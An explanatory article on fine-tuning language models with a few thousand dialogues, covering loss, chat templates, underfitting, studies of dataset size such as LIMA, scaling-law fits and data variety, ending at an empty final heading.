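# Underfitting and generalisation when language models are fine-tuned on a few thousand dialogues

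## What fine-tuning on a small dialogue dataset involves

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that only continues text. Most developers then train it further, on conversations among other things, until it answers users the way an assistant would and becomes a chat model. Supervised fine-tuning means further training of an existing base or chat model to predict the replies in a set of example conversations. A company might do it to give its support assistant a house tone, and several research groups have done it to make a general model talk more like a counsellor. The untuned model is the model before fine-tuning.

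The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training chat models, illustrates the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one with a question about the capital of France. A base model may continue the pattern by asking the same question about Germany and Italy, while a model trained on instructions and responses answers "Paris". According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source library, both kinds of model only continue a sequence of tokens.

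### From conversation to training data

Training software stores a conversation as a list of messages, or turns, each with a role. The system role holds standing instructions, the user role holds what the person wrote, and the assistant role holds the replies. A chat template turns this list into one sequence by putting special marker tokens around each message, such as one that opens the user's turn and one that closes it. When the model is in use, it receives a sequence that ends just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and it continues from there until it produces a closing marker. Templates differ even between chat models built from the same base model, and Hugging Face warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. Wrong markers may be the only reason a fine-tuned model replies badly.

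Every token in the flattened sequence then gets a weight, 1 if it counts towards training and 0 if it only serves as context. *Tutorial 201* from Thinking Machines, the company behind the Tinker fine-tuning service, shows the weights for a 100-token chat about the naked mole rat, which consists of an instruction to be concise, two questions and two answers. By default, only the last answer and its closing marker count, a total of 32 tokens. If the developer chooses to count all the assistant's messages, the total is 47. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of open training datasets, already counted all the assistant's replies, with the whole conversation in one sequence.

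Giving the user's words zero weight in the loss is a convention. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes it as the most common choice and reports 525 models trained with other weightings of prompt and response. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* doesn't follow the convention by default. With ordinary conversation data, it counts every token, including the user's, unless the developer turns on a setting to count only assistant messages. By default, it also keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each sequence, so it drops the end of a long conversation from the training data without warning.

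### The loss

What training reduces is the loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the words of the example replies. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use the standard form:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, x is everything before the reply, yₜ is the reply's token number t, and the sum runs over the reply's tokens. Suppose the reply is "Go on", which has three tokens: "Go", "on" and the closing marker. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5, the penalties are 1.386, 0.223 and 0.693 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. L is their sum, 2.303, or an average of 0.768 nats per token. If training raises the probability of "Go" to 0.5, L falls to 1.609. Some papers instead report perplexity, which Raschka defines as the exponential of the average loss. With the original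 probabilities, it is about 2.15.

For each term in this sum, the model is given the true earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. For example, the 0.8 for "on" is its probability given that the reply began with "Go", even though the model would have begun with something else three times in four.

In each update, the training software takes a batch of examples, averages the loss over their counted tokens and changes the model's weights once. An update may change all the weights or, as in LoRA, only a small added set. An epoch is one full pass through the data. With 3,000 examples and batches of 32, an epoch takes 94 updates.

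Validation loss is the same average, computed on replies held back from training. Lower is better, but the comparison only works between models that split text into tokens in the same way. Hugging Face warns that tokenisation directly affects perplexity, and it affects loss per token too. Validation loss also measures how well the model predicts the exact wording of each held-back reply, so it doesn't count equally good replies worded differently. Kopiczko and colleagues saw validation loss rise while their models solved more problems, though they tested mathematical and scientific reasoning rather than dialogue.

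### What "a few thousand examples" amounts to

A dataset of 3,000 conversations, each with four assistant turns of 150 tokens, has 1.8 million loss tokens (3,000 × 4 × 150) if all the replies count toward the loss. A developer can also split each conversation into four examples, each containing one reply and the history before it, a practice the RLHF Book calls unrolling. This produces 12,000 examples, but the number of loss tokens stays the same. With a batch size of 32, an epoch then takes 375 updates instead of 94. It also takes more computation, because the early turns are repeated across examples. If each user turn is 50 tokens long, the total processed per epoch rises from 2.4 million tokens to 6 million.

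Thinking Machines explains that some templates format an assistant message one way while the model is generating it and another way once it is part of the history, so no single sequence can give every reply its proper context. In the mole-rat chat, for example, the template puts an empty block for private reasoning before the last answer but not before the earlier one.

Cutting conversations into pairs can also put training text in the validation set. If a developer splits the 12,000 pairs at random, the second reply of a conversation may be used for training while the third is held back for validation, even though the history given with the third reply includes the second reply verbatim. The developer therefore has to keep all pairs from the same conversation in the same set.

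Papers count dialogue data in different ways, as counselling datasets show. Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026), in *Graph2Counsel*, list several such datasets alongside their own, also called Graph2Counsel. *DiaCBT* (2025) counts cases, each with five sessions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Counseling Cannot Be Achieved Overnight*, count the clients in their MusPsy dataset, who average 6.17 sessions each. *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026) describes a Japanese collection of hour-long sessions in which human counsellors played both counsellor and client. Multiplying by the published averages gives rough totals.

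| Dataset | Size as stated | Turns in each | Turns in all, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiaCBT | 108 cases | 265 | 28,600 |
| MAGneT | 442 sessions | 42 | 18,600 |
| Graph2Counsel | 760 sessions | 40 | 30,500 |
| MusPsy | 1,400 clients | 176 | 247,000 |
| SQPsychConv | 2,090 sessions | 34 | 71,000 |
| KokoroChat | 6,589 sessions | 91 | 600,000 |
| Psych8k | 8,187 question-and-answer pairs | 2 | 16,400 |

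Mandal and colleagues split their 760 sessions into 14,597 training pairs and MAGneT's 442 sessions into 8,840, each containing the full conversation history and one reply. For SQPsychConv, they used the 28,434 pairs released with the dataset, which give only the client's latest message as context. Although SQPsychConv has the most pairs, a model trained on it has no earlier turns from which to learn how a conversation develops.

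Token counts are a steadier measure, but they also have limits. In *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025) argue for reporting both the number of examples and their average length, because the make-up of the data affected accuracy in their experiments. Their formula uses only the product of the two, which is the token total, so it cannot by itself distinguish many short examples from a few long ones. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) lists diversity, redundancy, quality and relevance as other things a token count leaves out. For example, the 14,597 pairs from Graph2Counsel come from 760 sessions that GPT-4o wrote from 76 diagrams of clients' thoughts and feelings, ten sessions to a diagram. The diagrams come from the therapy of six patients at one clinic. Which of these numbers is the size of the dataset depends on what the model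 is supposed to learn from it. The thousands of pairs may be the right count for learning how to phrase a reply, but the count is closer to six for learning the range of problems people have.

A few thousand examples is a small dataset by any of these counts, and fine-tuning on it adjusts a model that can already converse. The RLHF Book estimates that a capable general assistant needs around a million prompts, but notes that small, focused datasets can do well in narrow domains such as chat.

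### Underfitting, overfitting and insufficient coverage

Suppose a developer wants a model to ask a question when a user has said too little, and to give advice once the user has said enough. In one training conversation, a user writes, "My sister has stopped talking to me." The example reply asks what happened. The user describes a quarrel at a wedding, and the next reply gives advice.

After fine-tuning, the developer gives the model that same first message, and it replies with sympathy and five tips for mending family relations, much as it did before. This is underfitting, because the model does not reproduce the pattern well even on its training data. More updates or a higher learning rate might fix it.

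A fine-tuned model may overfit, which means it learns details of the training examples at the expense of new cases. For example, it may correctly ask what happened when given a training dialogue about a family falling-out at a wedding. But when a new user writes only that his brother has stopped calling, it asks whether it was about the wedding.

If all 3,000 conversations open with a vague message from the user and a question in reply, a model can fit them perfectly with either the rule "ask when something is missing" or the rule "always ask first". A model that has learned the second rule will ask a new user what happened even if her first message describes a quarrel in full and asks only whether to write or to phone. This is a problem of insufficient coverage, because the data don't determine which rule the model learns. Further training on the same conversations provides no evidence for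 the right rule over the wrong one, and validation loss won't reveal the problem because the held-out conversations also open vaguely. The dataset needs conversations in which the user's first message is complete and the first reply answers it directly.

The causes can occur together. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on many sessions from the same few diagrams may overfit to those diagrams, and that invented client profiles may cover too few themes. Software settings can also leave gaps in the training data. A *DiaCBT* case averages 6,253 tokens over five sessions, or about 1,250 per session, so truncating at 1,024 tokens would remove the end of a typical session, and with it much of the data on how to close one.

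### How a fluent model can still underfit

Fluency comes from the earlier training, so it is almost no help in judging whether the fine-tuning worked. An underfitted base model may ramble or fail to stop, but an underfitted chat model keeps writing the same smooth, polite replies it wrote before fine-tuning.

The loss is also a poor indicator of whether the model has learned to choose the right kind of reply. Suppose a 150-token reply has an average loss of 1 nat per token, and its first token determines whether it asks or advises. If the model gives the correct first token a probability of 0.2, that token contributes 1.61 of the 150 nats. Raising that probability to 1 would lower the average only from 1.00 to about 0.99, yet a model left at 0.2 makes the wrong choice four times in five. The loss on the other 149 tokens doesn't reflect this error, because the model predicts each of them with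 the correct first token already in context. The dataset of 3,000 conversations contains 12,000 such choices among 1.8 million loss tokens.

Fine-tuning responds most strongly to badly predicted tokens, because the gradient on the model's score for the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the assistant should always ask a question before advising, a small dataset would probably teach this quickly. Learning is harder when the choice between asking and advising depends on the conversation history. Examples where the assistant asks and examples where it advises then push the probabilities of the same opening words in opposite directions, and much of the effect cancels until the model learns what in the conversation distinguishes the two cases.

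Kopiczko and colleagues observed something similar with long worked solutions to reasoning problems. After a single pass over 51,200 examples, their model's top prediction matched about 76% of the tokens in a sample of its training answers. But on test problems, only 24% of single-pass models' attempts finished before the length limit. That share rose to nearly 89% with 32 passes over smaller sets. Each training answer ends only once, possibly after thousands of tokens, so stopping also contributes little to the average over tokens. The comparison with dialogue is loose because the study used base models and did not establish why repetition helped.

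### Three senses of generalisation

"Generalise" can mean different things when applied to a fine-tuned model. In the narrowest sense, the model handles new conversations like those it was trained on, such as a session of similar length with another client who has similar worries. Held-out conversations test this, and so do simulated clients resembling those in the training data.

It is harder to get the behaviour to carry over to new topics or longer conversations. Wang and colleagues tested counselling models over six successive sessions with clients simulated by GPT-4o. Models trained on single-session datasets largely repeated themselves after the second session. The model trained on MusPsy kept progressing, but it also had a written memory of past sessions and a plan for the next. A version without these did markedly worse, though still better than some rivals, so the data account for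 only part of the gain.

A fine-tuned model that does well in one kind of conversation may not do well in another. Mandal and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter chat model on four different counselling datasets and used GPT-4o to judge the four resulting versions. On single replies to written questions, the MAGneT version came second, scoring 4.12 out of 5. In simulated sessions of up to 40 turns, it came last, scoring 3.26 out of 4 while the others scored 3.58 to 3.81. The two tests used different criteria, which may explain some of the change in ranking.

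The widest sense of generalisation concerns behaviour in different tasks, such as arithmetic, programming or refusing a dangerous request. People fine-tuning a model often hope this behaviour won't change. Training on counselling dialogues might leave these abilities alone, weaken them, or spread a habit, such as answering every question with a question, to tasks where it is unwanted. Counselling scores can't show which of these has happened.

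## How the number of examples changes what is learned

In 2023, developers commonly used tens of thousands of examples or more to turn a base model into an assistant. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued that 1,000 good examples would be enough. Its models are now several generations old, and later work has narrowed the claim, but it is still the usual starting point for arguments about small datasets.

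### One thousand examples and a hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues collected 750 prompts and replies from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote another 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Each of the 1,000 examples was one prompt with one reply, and together they came to about 750,000 tokens. The researchers trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on them for 15 epochs, or about 470 updates. They chose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. They couldn't rely on validation loss for this, because perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange text got worse while the replies got better.

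Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other models as they stood in April 2023, using 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's reply as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. They preferred GPT-4's reply to LIMA's in the remaining 57% of cases. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size that the researchers had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

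"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain this. The hypothesis is that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning the later training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model's training text includes forum threads, manuals, sermons and exam papers, and the model can continue any of them. On this view, a small set of examples is enough for fine-tuning to select one kind of text, the helpful reply.

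Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of quantity directly by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers, the largest 16 times the size of the smallest. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the model's replies from 1 to 6, and the average grade stayed flat. The scale could register some differences, since models trained on filtered and unfiltered answers scored half a point apart. But the added examples were all well-liked answers to self-contained questions, and the grade was a broad impression of helpfulness. The hypothesis predicts this result, but it would also occur if grades stopped rising once replies looked right. The result also doesn't make 1,000 examples a safe minimum, because the researchers found that training at this model size was steadier with at least 2,000.

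In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama base models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on portions of ShareGPT, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT and other chatbots. The portions held 336, 1,344, 5,378, 21,515 and 86,060 items. The paper describes the items both as multi-turn histories and as queries with responses, so it is unclear what counts as one item. General chat ability, measured with the multi-turn questions of MT-Bench, appeared between 336 and 1,344 items and improved only slowly over the next 64-fold increase. Maths accuracy, by contrast, kept rising as the number of worked solutions grew from 430 to 110,142.

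Some of the early jump in chat ability may come from the number of updates. Every run lasted three epochs, so training on 336 examples takes 63 updates with the batch size of 16 given in the main text, or eight or nine with the batch size of 128 given in the appendix. A model can easily be underfitted after nine updates, regardless of what is in its training data.

### Format after 100 examples, reasoning after thousands

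Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the evidence for the hypothesis came from chat-style prompts and preference votes. They instead used tasks with checkable results: school maths problems, multihop questions (which need two facts in sequence), programming, and following explicit instructions, such as to write a bulleted list. Each example was one prompt with one reply. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as the task had, for three epochs. They used smaller batches for smaller sets, so even 100 examples gave 150 updates.

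Performance followed a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

Here P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on maths, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve gives 35.5% at 100 examples, 48.0% at 1,000 and 62.4% at 7,500. Doubling the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/7.66), or about 1.09.

For instruction following, the gain depended on the dataset. Doubling the number of examples multiplied the score by 1.06 with Conifer, whose prompts are full of explicit constraints like those in the test, but by only 1.03 with Dolly, whose prompts are ordinary questions. So the number of examples a developer needs depends partly on how closely those examples resemble the desired behaviour.

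The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it has no upper limit. For Llama 3 8B on maths, it predicts a score above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples. It also predicts a score of zero without fine-tuning. Within the range tested, though, it describes steady improvement with diminishing returns, and the maths score was still rising at the largest number of examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error to find out what was improving. The maths training data broke each problem into smaller questions, answered them in turn, and put the result after a marker. Llama 3 8B had largely stopped making errors in this format after 100 examples, but its reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling at 1,000 examples and again with the full set. They also report that total errors tracked reasoning errors more closely than format errors (r² of 0.98 against 0.93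 on maths). The separate error counts are better evidence, because that comparison uses only four versions of one model.

They challenged the other half of the hypothesis, about knowledge, with 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. Fine-tuning the base model on one question about each event raised its score on harder, related questions from 12% to 37%. If the model had first learned to answer multihop questions, the same training raised the score from 27% to 55%. The model had therefore learned new facts and could use some of them. But the fine-tuned base model answered only 65% of its 100 training questions correctly, so it had underfit them.

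### What a preference test rewards

The same study compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task in question. GPT-4o chose between their replies, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study.

| | Maths: LIMA data | Maths: task data | Multihop: LIMA data | Multihop: task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% | 21% | 36% |
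| Judge preferred | 84.4% | 0.24% | 20% | 57% |

On maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right a third as often as the other. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to that model's chatbot-style answers, which contrast with the terse layout of the maths data. On the multihop questions, however, the judge preferred the more accurate model. A developer can therefore only tell whether the judge's preference matches accuracy on a given task by checking the answers some other way.

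This weakens LIMA's flat curve as evidence that learning stops early. It weakens the comparison with GPT-4 and the other models less, because human workers chose the preferred responses and many of the prompts, such as requests for advice or a short story, had no single right answer. Much dialogue, including counselling, has no single right answer either, and a judge that rewards warm, well-organised replies may give the same mark to a model that asked the necessary question and to one that skipped it.

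### The hypothesis as a length of program

Part of this dispute is about words. Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" precisely, and their critics took the hypothesis to mean that performance should saturate after a few examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace these words with a quantity, the length of the shortest computer program that brings a given model up to a given score:

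C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : P, given θ, scores at least δ on T }

T is the task, δ is the target score, P is a program, and θ is the model's weights, which P may use without their size counting towards its length. Under this version of the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without a pre-trained model need only a short one with it.

Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers built programs and measured their size. Some contained a compressed prompt, some a trained adapter, and some a compressed set of training examples together with the code to fine-tune on them. The researchers used the model itself to compress text. A piece of text to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, which is the training loss converted from nats to bits. The reply "Go on" from the earlier example, with a loss of 2.303 nats, would take 3.3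 bits. At an average of 1 nat per token, the replies in a set of 3,000 conversations with 1.8 million loss tokens would take about 2.6 million bits, or 325 kilobytes.

A program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the open model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school maths, while none of the untuned models had exceeded 29.6%. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones barely improved on that. For a smaller model, SmolLM3 3B, the maths score didn't level off until the program reached about 6 gigabytes.

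Vergara-Browne and colleagues also answer Raghavendra and colleagues by arguing that a small amount of information can produce a large early gain, while the last few points may need much more, so a curve that is still rising doesn't refute the hypothesis. They decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, before adaptation counts as superficial, which makes the restated claim easier to measure and harder to refute.

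The new version also differs from LIMA's original hypothesis, because it is about how much information fine-tuning adds, whereas LIMA's was that fine-tuning teaches format. The rule "ask when something is missing, otherwise answer" is very short, but it isn't a matter of format. Even when a program is short, a few examples may not be enough to find it. The researchers count the size of the finished adapter but not the data used to train it, so a small adapter may still have needed thousands of examples.

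They also measured models that had already been through post-training, the stage that produces a chat model. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its best maths score. For the post-trained models, anything beyond roughly 1 kilobyte made little difference. Post-training had included the training data for this maths test, which may explain part of the effect. Still, the difference suggests why results from base models, including LIMA's, can mislead someone who fine-tunes a chat model. The chat model has already made the large early gains in format, so any benefit from a new dataset has to come from what earlier training didn't cover.

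### Fresh examples on four customer tasks

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements. All three work at Baseten, an AI infrastructure company, and their data come from four of its customers' tasks, which they call support, leasing, security and docs. In the main runs, they trained models for one epoch on 5,000 examples, each pairing a long input with the output the model should produce.

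| Task | What the evaluation scores | Input tokens per example | Reply tokens per example | Loss tokens in 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Following instructions | 5,513 | 167 | 0.83 million |
| Leasing | Avoiding critical errors | 8,974 | 219 | 1.10 million |
| Security | Matching a list of findings | 12,959 | 998 | 4.99 million |
| Docs | Markup and writing | 20,084 | 3,019 | 15.09 million |

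These averages use the Qwen3 tokenizer. The same 5,000 examples can thus provide 0.8 million or 15 million loss tokens.

The researchers fine-tuned six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion, and three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The largest mixture-of-experts model has 235 billion parameters. The researchers call the starting points base models, but the three mixture-of-experts models are chat models, and the untuned 8-billion-parameter models already followed instructions well. They tried both LoRA and training all the weights on every model. The main sweep varied learning rate and batch size over 1,008 planned runs on the first nine models. The researchers kept the 970 runs that ended with a lower validation loss than the untuned model. Smaller sets of runs varied the adapter, the optimiser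 (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the number of epochs and the amount of data.

A model wrote the training replies. It drafted an output for each input, an evaluator graded the draft and explained what was wrong, and the model revised it until it passed. The evaluator applied criteria that Baseten had worked out with the customer's experts, and GPT-5.5 later graded the fine-tuned models against the same criteria. Because every training reply had to meet these criteria, the data is unusually consistent, and a change in loss is unlikely to reflect contradictory examples. The shared criteria also mean that the judge isn't independent of the data, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge. A high score shows that a model has learned to satisfy the evaluator, and errors that the evaluator misses remain in the training data as well.

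One study measured the value of more data by training Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples from leasing and security, using LoRA with fixed settings and a single epoch. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cut validation loss by about 20% on leasing and about 8% on security. These percentages were nearly the same at all three model sizes, although the larger models had lower losses throughout.

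Tripling the examples in one epoch also triples the updates, here from 625 to 1,875, so the drop could in principle have occurred because 625 updates on 5,000 examples left the model underfitted. A separate comparison with repeated passes over the smaller set suggests that the new examples themselves mattered. The study can't separate the effect of more examples from that of more tokens, because the two rise together within a task.

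It is less clear how much a 20% lower loss improves the output for a user. In the runs with 5,000 examples, lower validation loss generally went with output that was judged better when model, task and tuning method were the same. Those runs varied learning rate and batch size, so the relationship may not hold when the amount of data changes. The lower loss was also measured with examples that had all passed the same evaluation, so a developer who triples a dataset by lowering the standard for inclusion shouldn't expect the same reduction.

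### Which curves level off

In *DS²-Instruct*, Xu, Samia and Liu (2026) used a large model to write questions and answers in fields such as finance, medicine and logic, then fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on 1,000 to 6,000 of these pairs. Scores on all three datasets in this test rose with the amount of data and were still rising at 6,000 pairs.

Some of that rise may come from learning the answer format after all. In the study's main results, untuned Mistral scored 8.64% on GPQA, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. A model that does worse than guessing is probably failing to give its answer in a form the marking software can read. After training on 6,000 pairs, Mistral scored 30.16%, not far above chance. Qwen2.5 7B, which started much higher, gained far less. Its average over seven tests rose from 48.9% to 55.0%, while Mistral's rose from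 9.7% to 37.8%.

*SFT-TA* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found a much earlier peak. GPT-4o, fine-tuned to extract themes from group interviews with parents of children with a heart condition, performed best with about 300 examples. However, those examples were ten themes written by human analysts, each paraphrased 30 times. More paraphrases could teach the model little beyond new wordings of the same themes, so an early peak is unsurprising.

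| Study | What the examples were | Range | Measure | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Paraphrases of ten themes | Hundreds | Similarity to human themes | Peak near 300 |
| Dong and colleagues | Chats with chatbots | 336 to 86,060 | Judge's grade | Slow after 1,344 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Forum answers | 16-fold increase | Judge's grade | Flat |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Worked maths problems | 100 to 7,500 | Correct answers | Still rising |
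| Xu and colleagues | Synthetic questions in special fields | 1,000 to 6,000 | Correct answers | Still rising |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Customer tasks | 5,000 to 15,000 | Validation loss | Still falling |

Results level off early in studies that use a judge to score general chat, or that train on repetitive data. They keep improving with more examples in studies that use tasks with right answers, or that measure loss. Because the kind of task and the kind of measurement change together, these studies don't show that chat needs little data and reasoning needs a lot. The maths comparison above shows that changing the measurement alone can reverse a ranking.

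The error counts from Raghavendra and colleagues are the best guide to dialogue, because they cover errors of form and substance separately within one task and one set of models. If dialogue behaves similarly, a model could learn a house tone from a hundred or a few hundred consistent examples, while its choice of when to ask and when to advise kept improving as the number of examples rose into the thousands. This is an analogy, since none of the six studies in the table measured conversational judgement at several dataset sizes.

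### Fitting a power law to two points

A developer who has trained on 5,000 and 15,000 examples will want to know whether it is worth collecting 45,000. The usual tool is a scaling law, a formula fitted to results at several sizes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted one to models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation:

L = A · X^(−α) · D^(−β) + E

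L is the loss, D the number of fine-tuning examples, and X another quantity such as model size. E is the part of the loss that more data cannot remove, and A, α and β are constants fitted to the results. Because the terms in D and X multiply, more data reduces the loss above E by the same proportion at every model size. O'Neill and colleagues' leasing and security results roughly fit that pattern.

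Zhang and colleagues usually found a larger exponent β when they trained all the weights than when they used LoRA, so full training gained more from extra data. However, their smallest dataset had 8,000 examples, and the smallest they used for full training had 100,000. They attribute some of the poor fits to unstable training and overfitting, both of which are harder to avoid with small datasets.

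The leasing result makes a convenient worked example. Set the loss at 5,000 examples to 1, so that at 15,000 it is 0.80. With the model fixed and no floor, the law reduces to L = A · D^(−β), and two points determine β:

β = ln(1 / 0.80) / ln(15,000 / 5,000) = 0.223 / 1.099 = 0.203

Halving the loss would then take 2^(1/0.203), or about 30 times the data, roughly 150,000 examples. But "about 20%" is a rounded figure, and an error of two percentage points either way changes the estimate by more than a factor of two. If the true drop was 18%, β is 0.181 and halving the loss takes 232,000 examples. If it was 22%, β is 0.226 and halving the loss takes 107,000.

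The floor, E, is a bigger problem because including it leaves three unknowns and only two measurements. Any floor below 0.80 therefore gives a curve that passes exactly through both points. The table shows three of these curves.

| Assumed floor E | Exponent β | Loss at 1,000 | Loss at 10,000 | Loss at 45,000 | Loss at 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.56 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
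| 0.75 | 1.46 | 3.39 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Tripling the data again would cut the loss by another 20% on the first curve but by only 5% on the last, after which more data would barely reduce it. The two measurements don't favour either curve.

A third run at 10,000 examples would hardly help tell the curves apart, because they differ there by at most 0.03, and the first two by less than 0.01. A run at 1,000 examples would distinguish them much better, and it can use a random subset of the data the developer already has. This run should have enough updates to learn the subset, or underfitting will raise its loss and make extra data look more valuable than it is.

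Scaling-law estimates can be imprecise even with a fair number of points. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the safe minimum at about five sizes. They didn't fit a law to their data-size results, but they did fit one for model size, using six Qwen3 models and including a floor. For leasing with LoRA, the estimated exponent was 0.31, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.70.

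## Variety and quality of the training conversations

A model can learn much more from a thousand added conversations if they cover new situations than if they retell a few old ones. A scaling law does not reflect this difference, because it counts every added example alike.

### Thirty templates or a thousand situations

Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 conversations and wants the model to ask for missing information when it needs it and otherwise answer. The developer could write 30 templates and fill in each one 100 times with different names, places and phrasing, or write 1,000 situations with three conversations each. If the conversations are equally long, both datasets have the same number of loss tokens and take the same number of updates per epoch.

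The datasets differ in how many wrong rules they contradict. "Ask whenever the message is short" is a wrong rule that usually gives the right decision, because short messages often leave something out. A dataset exposes it only if it contains a short message that is complete or a long one that isn't. If a wrong rule agrees with the right one in a share a of all situations, the chance that K independently chosen situations never contradict it is

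P = a^K

Filling in a template again doesn't raise K, because the new names leave the right decision unchanged.

| Share of situations where the rules agree | Chance that 30 templates never contradict the wrong rule | Chance that 1,000 situations never do |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 74% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 37% |

Examples that contradict the wrong rule don't guarantee that the model learns the right one. In the middle row, about ten of the 1,000 situations contradict the wrong rule. They account for only 30 conversations, which may have little effect on the loss. If one of the 30 templates contradicts it, the dataset has 100 such conversations, but the model can learn them all as a single exception.

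The situations also have to differ in whatever determines the right reply. If conversations on a thousand topics all opened with a vague message, a model could still fit them by always asking a question first. The three conversations about each situation can help if one opens vaguely and another opens with the full details. These two may share most of their wording but need different first replies, so the model can't predict the right reply from the topic alone.

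### LIMA's two comparisons

The LIMA study includes an early test of variety and another of quality, both with 2,000 examples of one prompt and one reply. Zhou and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter model and six-point ChatGPT grades as in their test of quantity. To test variety, they compared training on filtered Stack Exchange answers, which cover subjects from programming to travel, with training on wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. The Stack Exchange model scored significantly higher. The researchers acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. Length may be one of them, since the wikiHow replies in LIMA's main dataset averaged 1,811 tokens and the Stack Exchange replies about 525.

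To test the effect of quality, they compared filtered with unfiltered Stack Exchange answers, and the filtered set gave the half-point advantage mentioned earlier. The filters required a high score from the site's users, but they also removed short answers, very long ones and any written in the first person. Some of the advantage may therefore come from answers that looked more like an assistant's replies, rather than from better advice.

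Zhou and colleagues also added 30 multi-turn dialogues to LIMA's 1,000 single-turn examples. This increased the data by only 3%, but it supplied a kind of example that had been missing. In ten test conversations, the share of replies they rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The test was small, and the researchers rated the replies themselves.

### Variety at a fixed size

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, avoided comparing two sources by drawing every dataset from one pool of 117,000 single-turn prompts. They had one 70-billion-parameter model write new replies to all of them, to even out the quality. They then built datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples that differed in the number of topics, of finer tags such as the user's intent, or of distinct tokens (excluding very common and very rare tokens). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each dataset, and a judge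 compared each model with one trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 meant the two were equal. The table shows the fitted change in score from the least to the most varied dataset.

| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of prompts | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of prompts | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in prompts | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
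| Topics of replies | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of replies | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in replies | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

Variety in what users asked for helped most in the smallest datasets, so it may matter even more at 3,000 examples, though the study didn't test datasets that small. Variety in the wording of prompts made results worse. The researchers suggest that the model needs to see some phrasings repeatedly.

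Varied vocabulary in the replies produced the largest gain. Longer replies also tended to go with higher scores, but the gain from vocabulary remained when the researchers held replies to about 500 tokens. A more serious doubt is that the same model wrote the training replies and acted as the judge, so a high score may partly reflect close imitation. A company that wants a consistent house tone may also not want the widest possible vocabulary.

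### When more variety gives worse results

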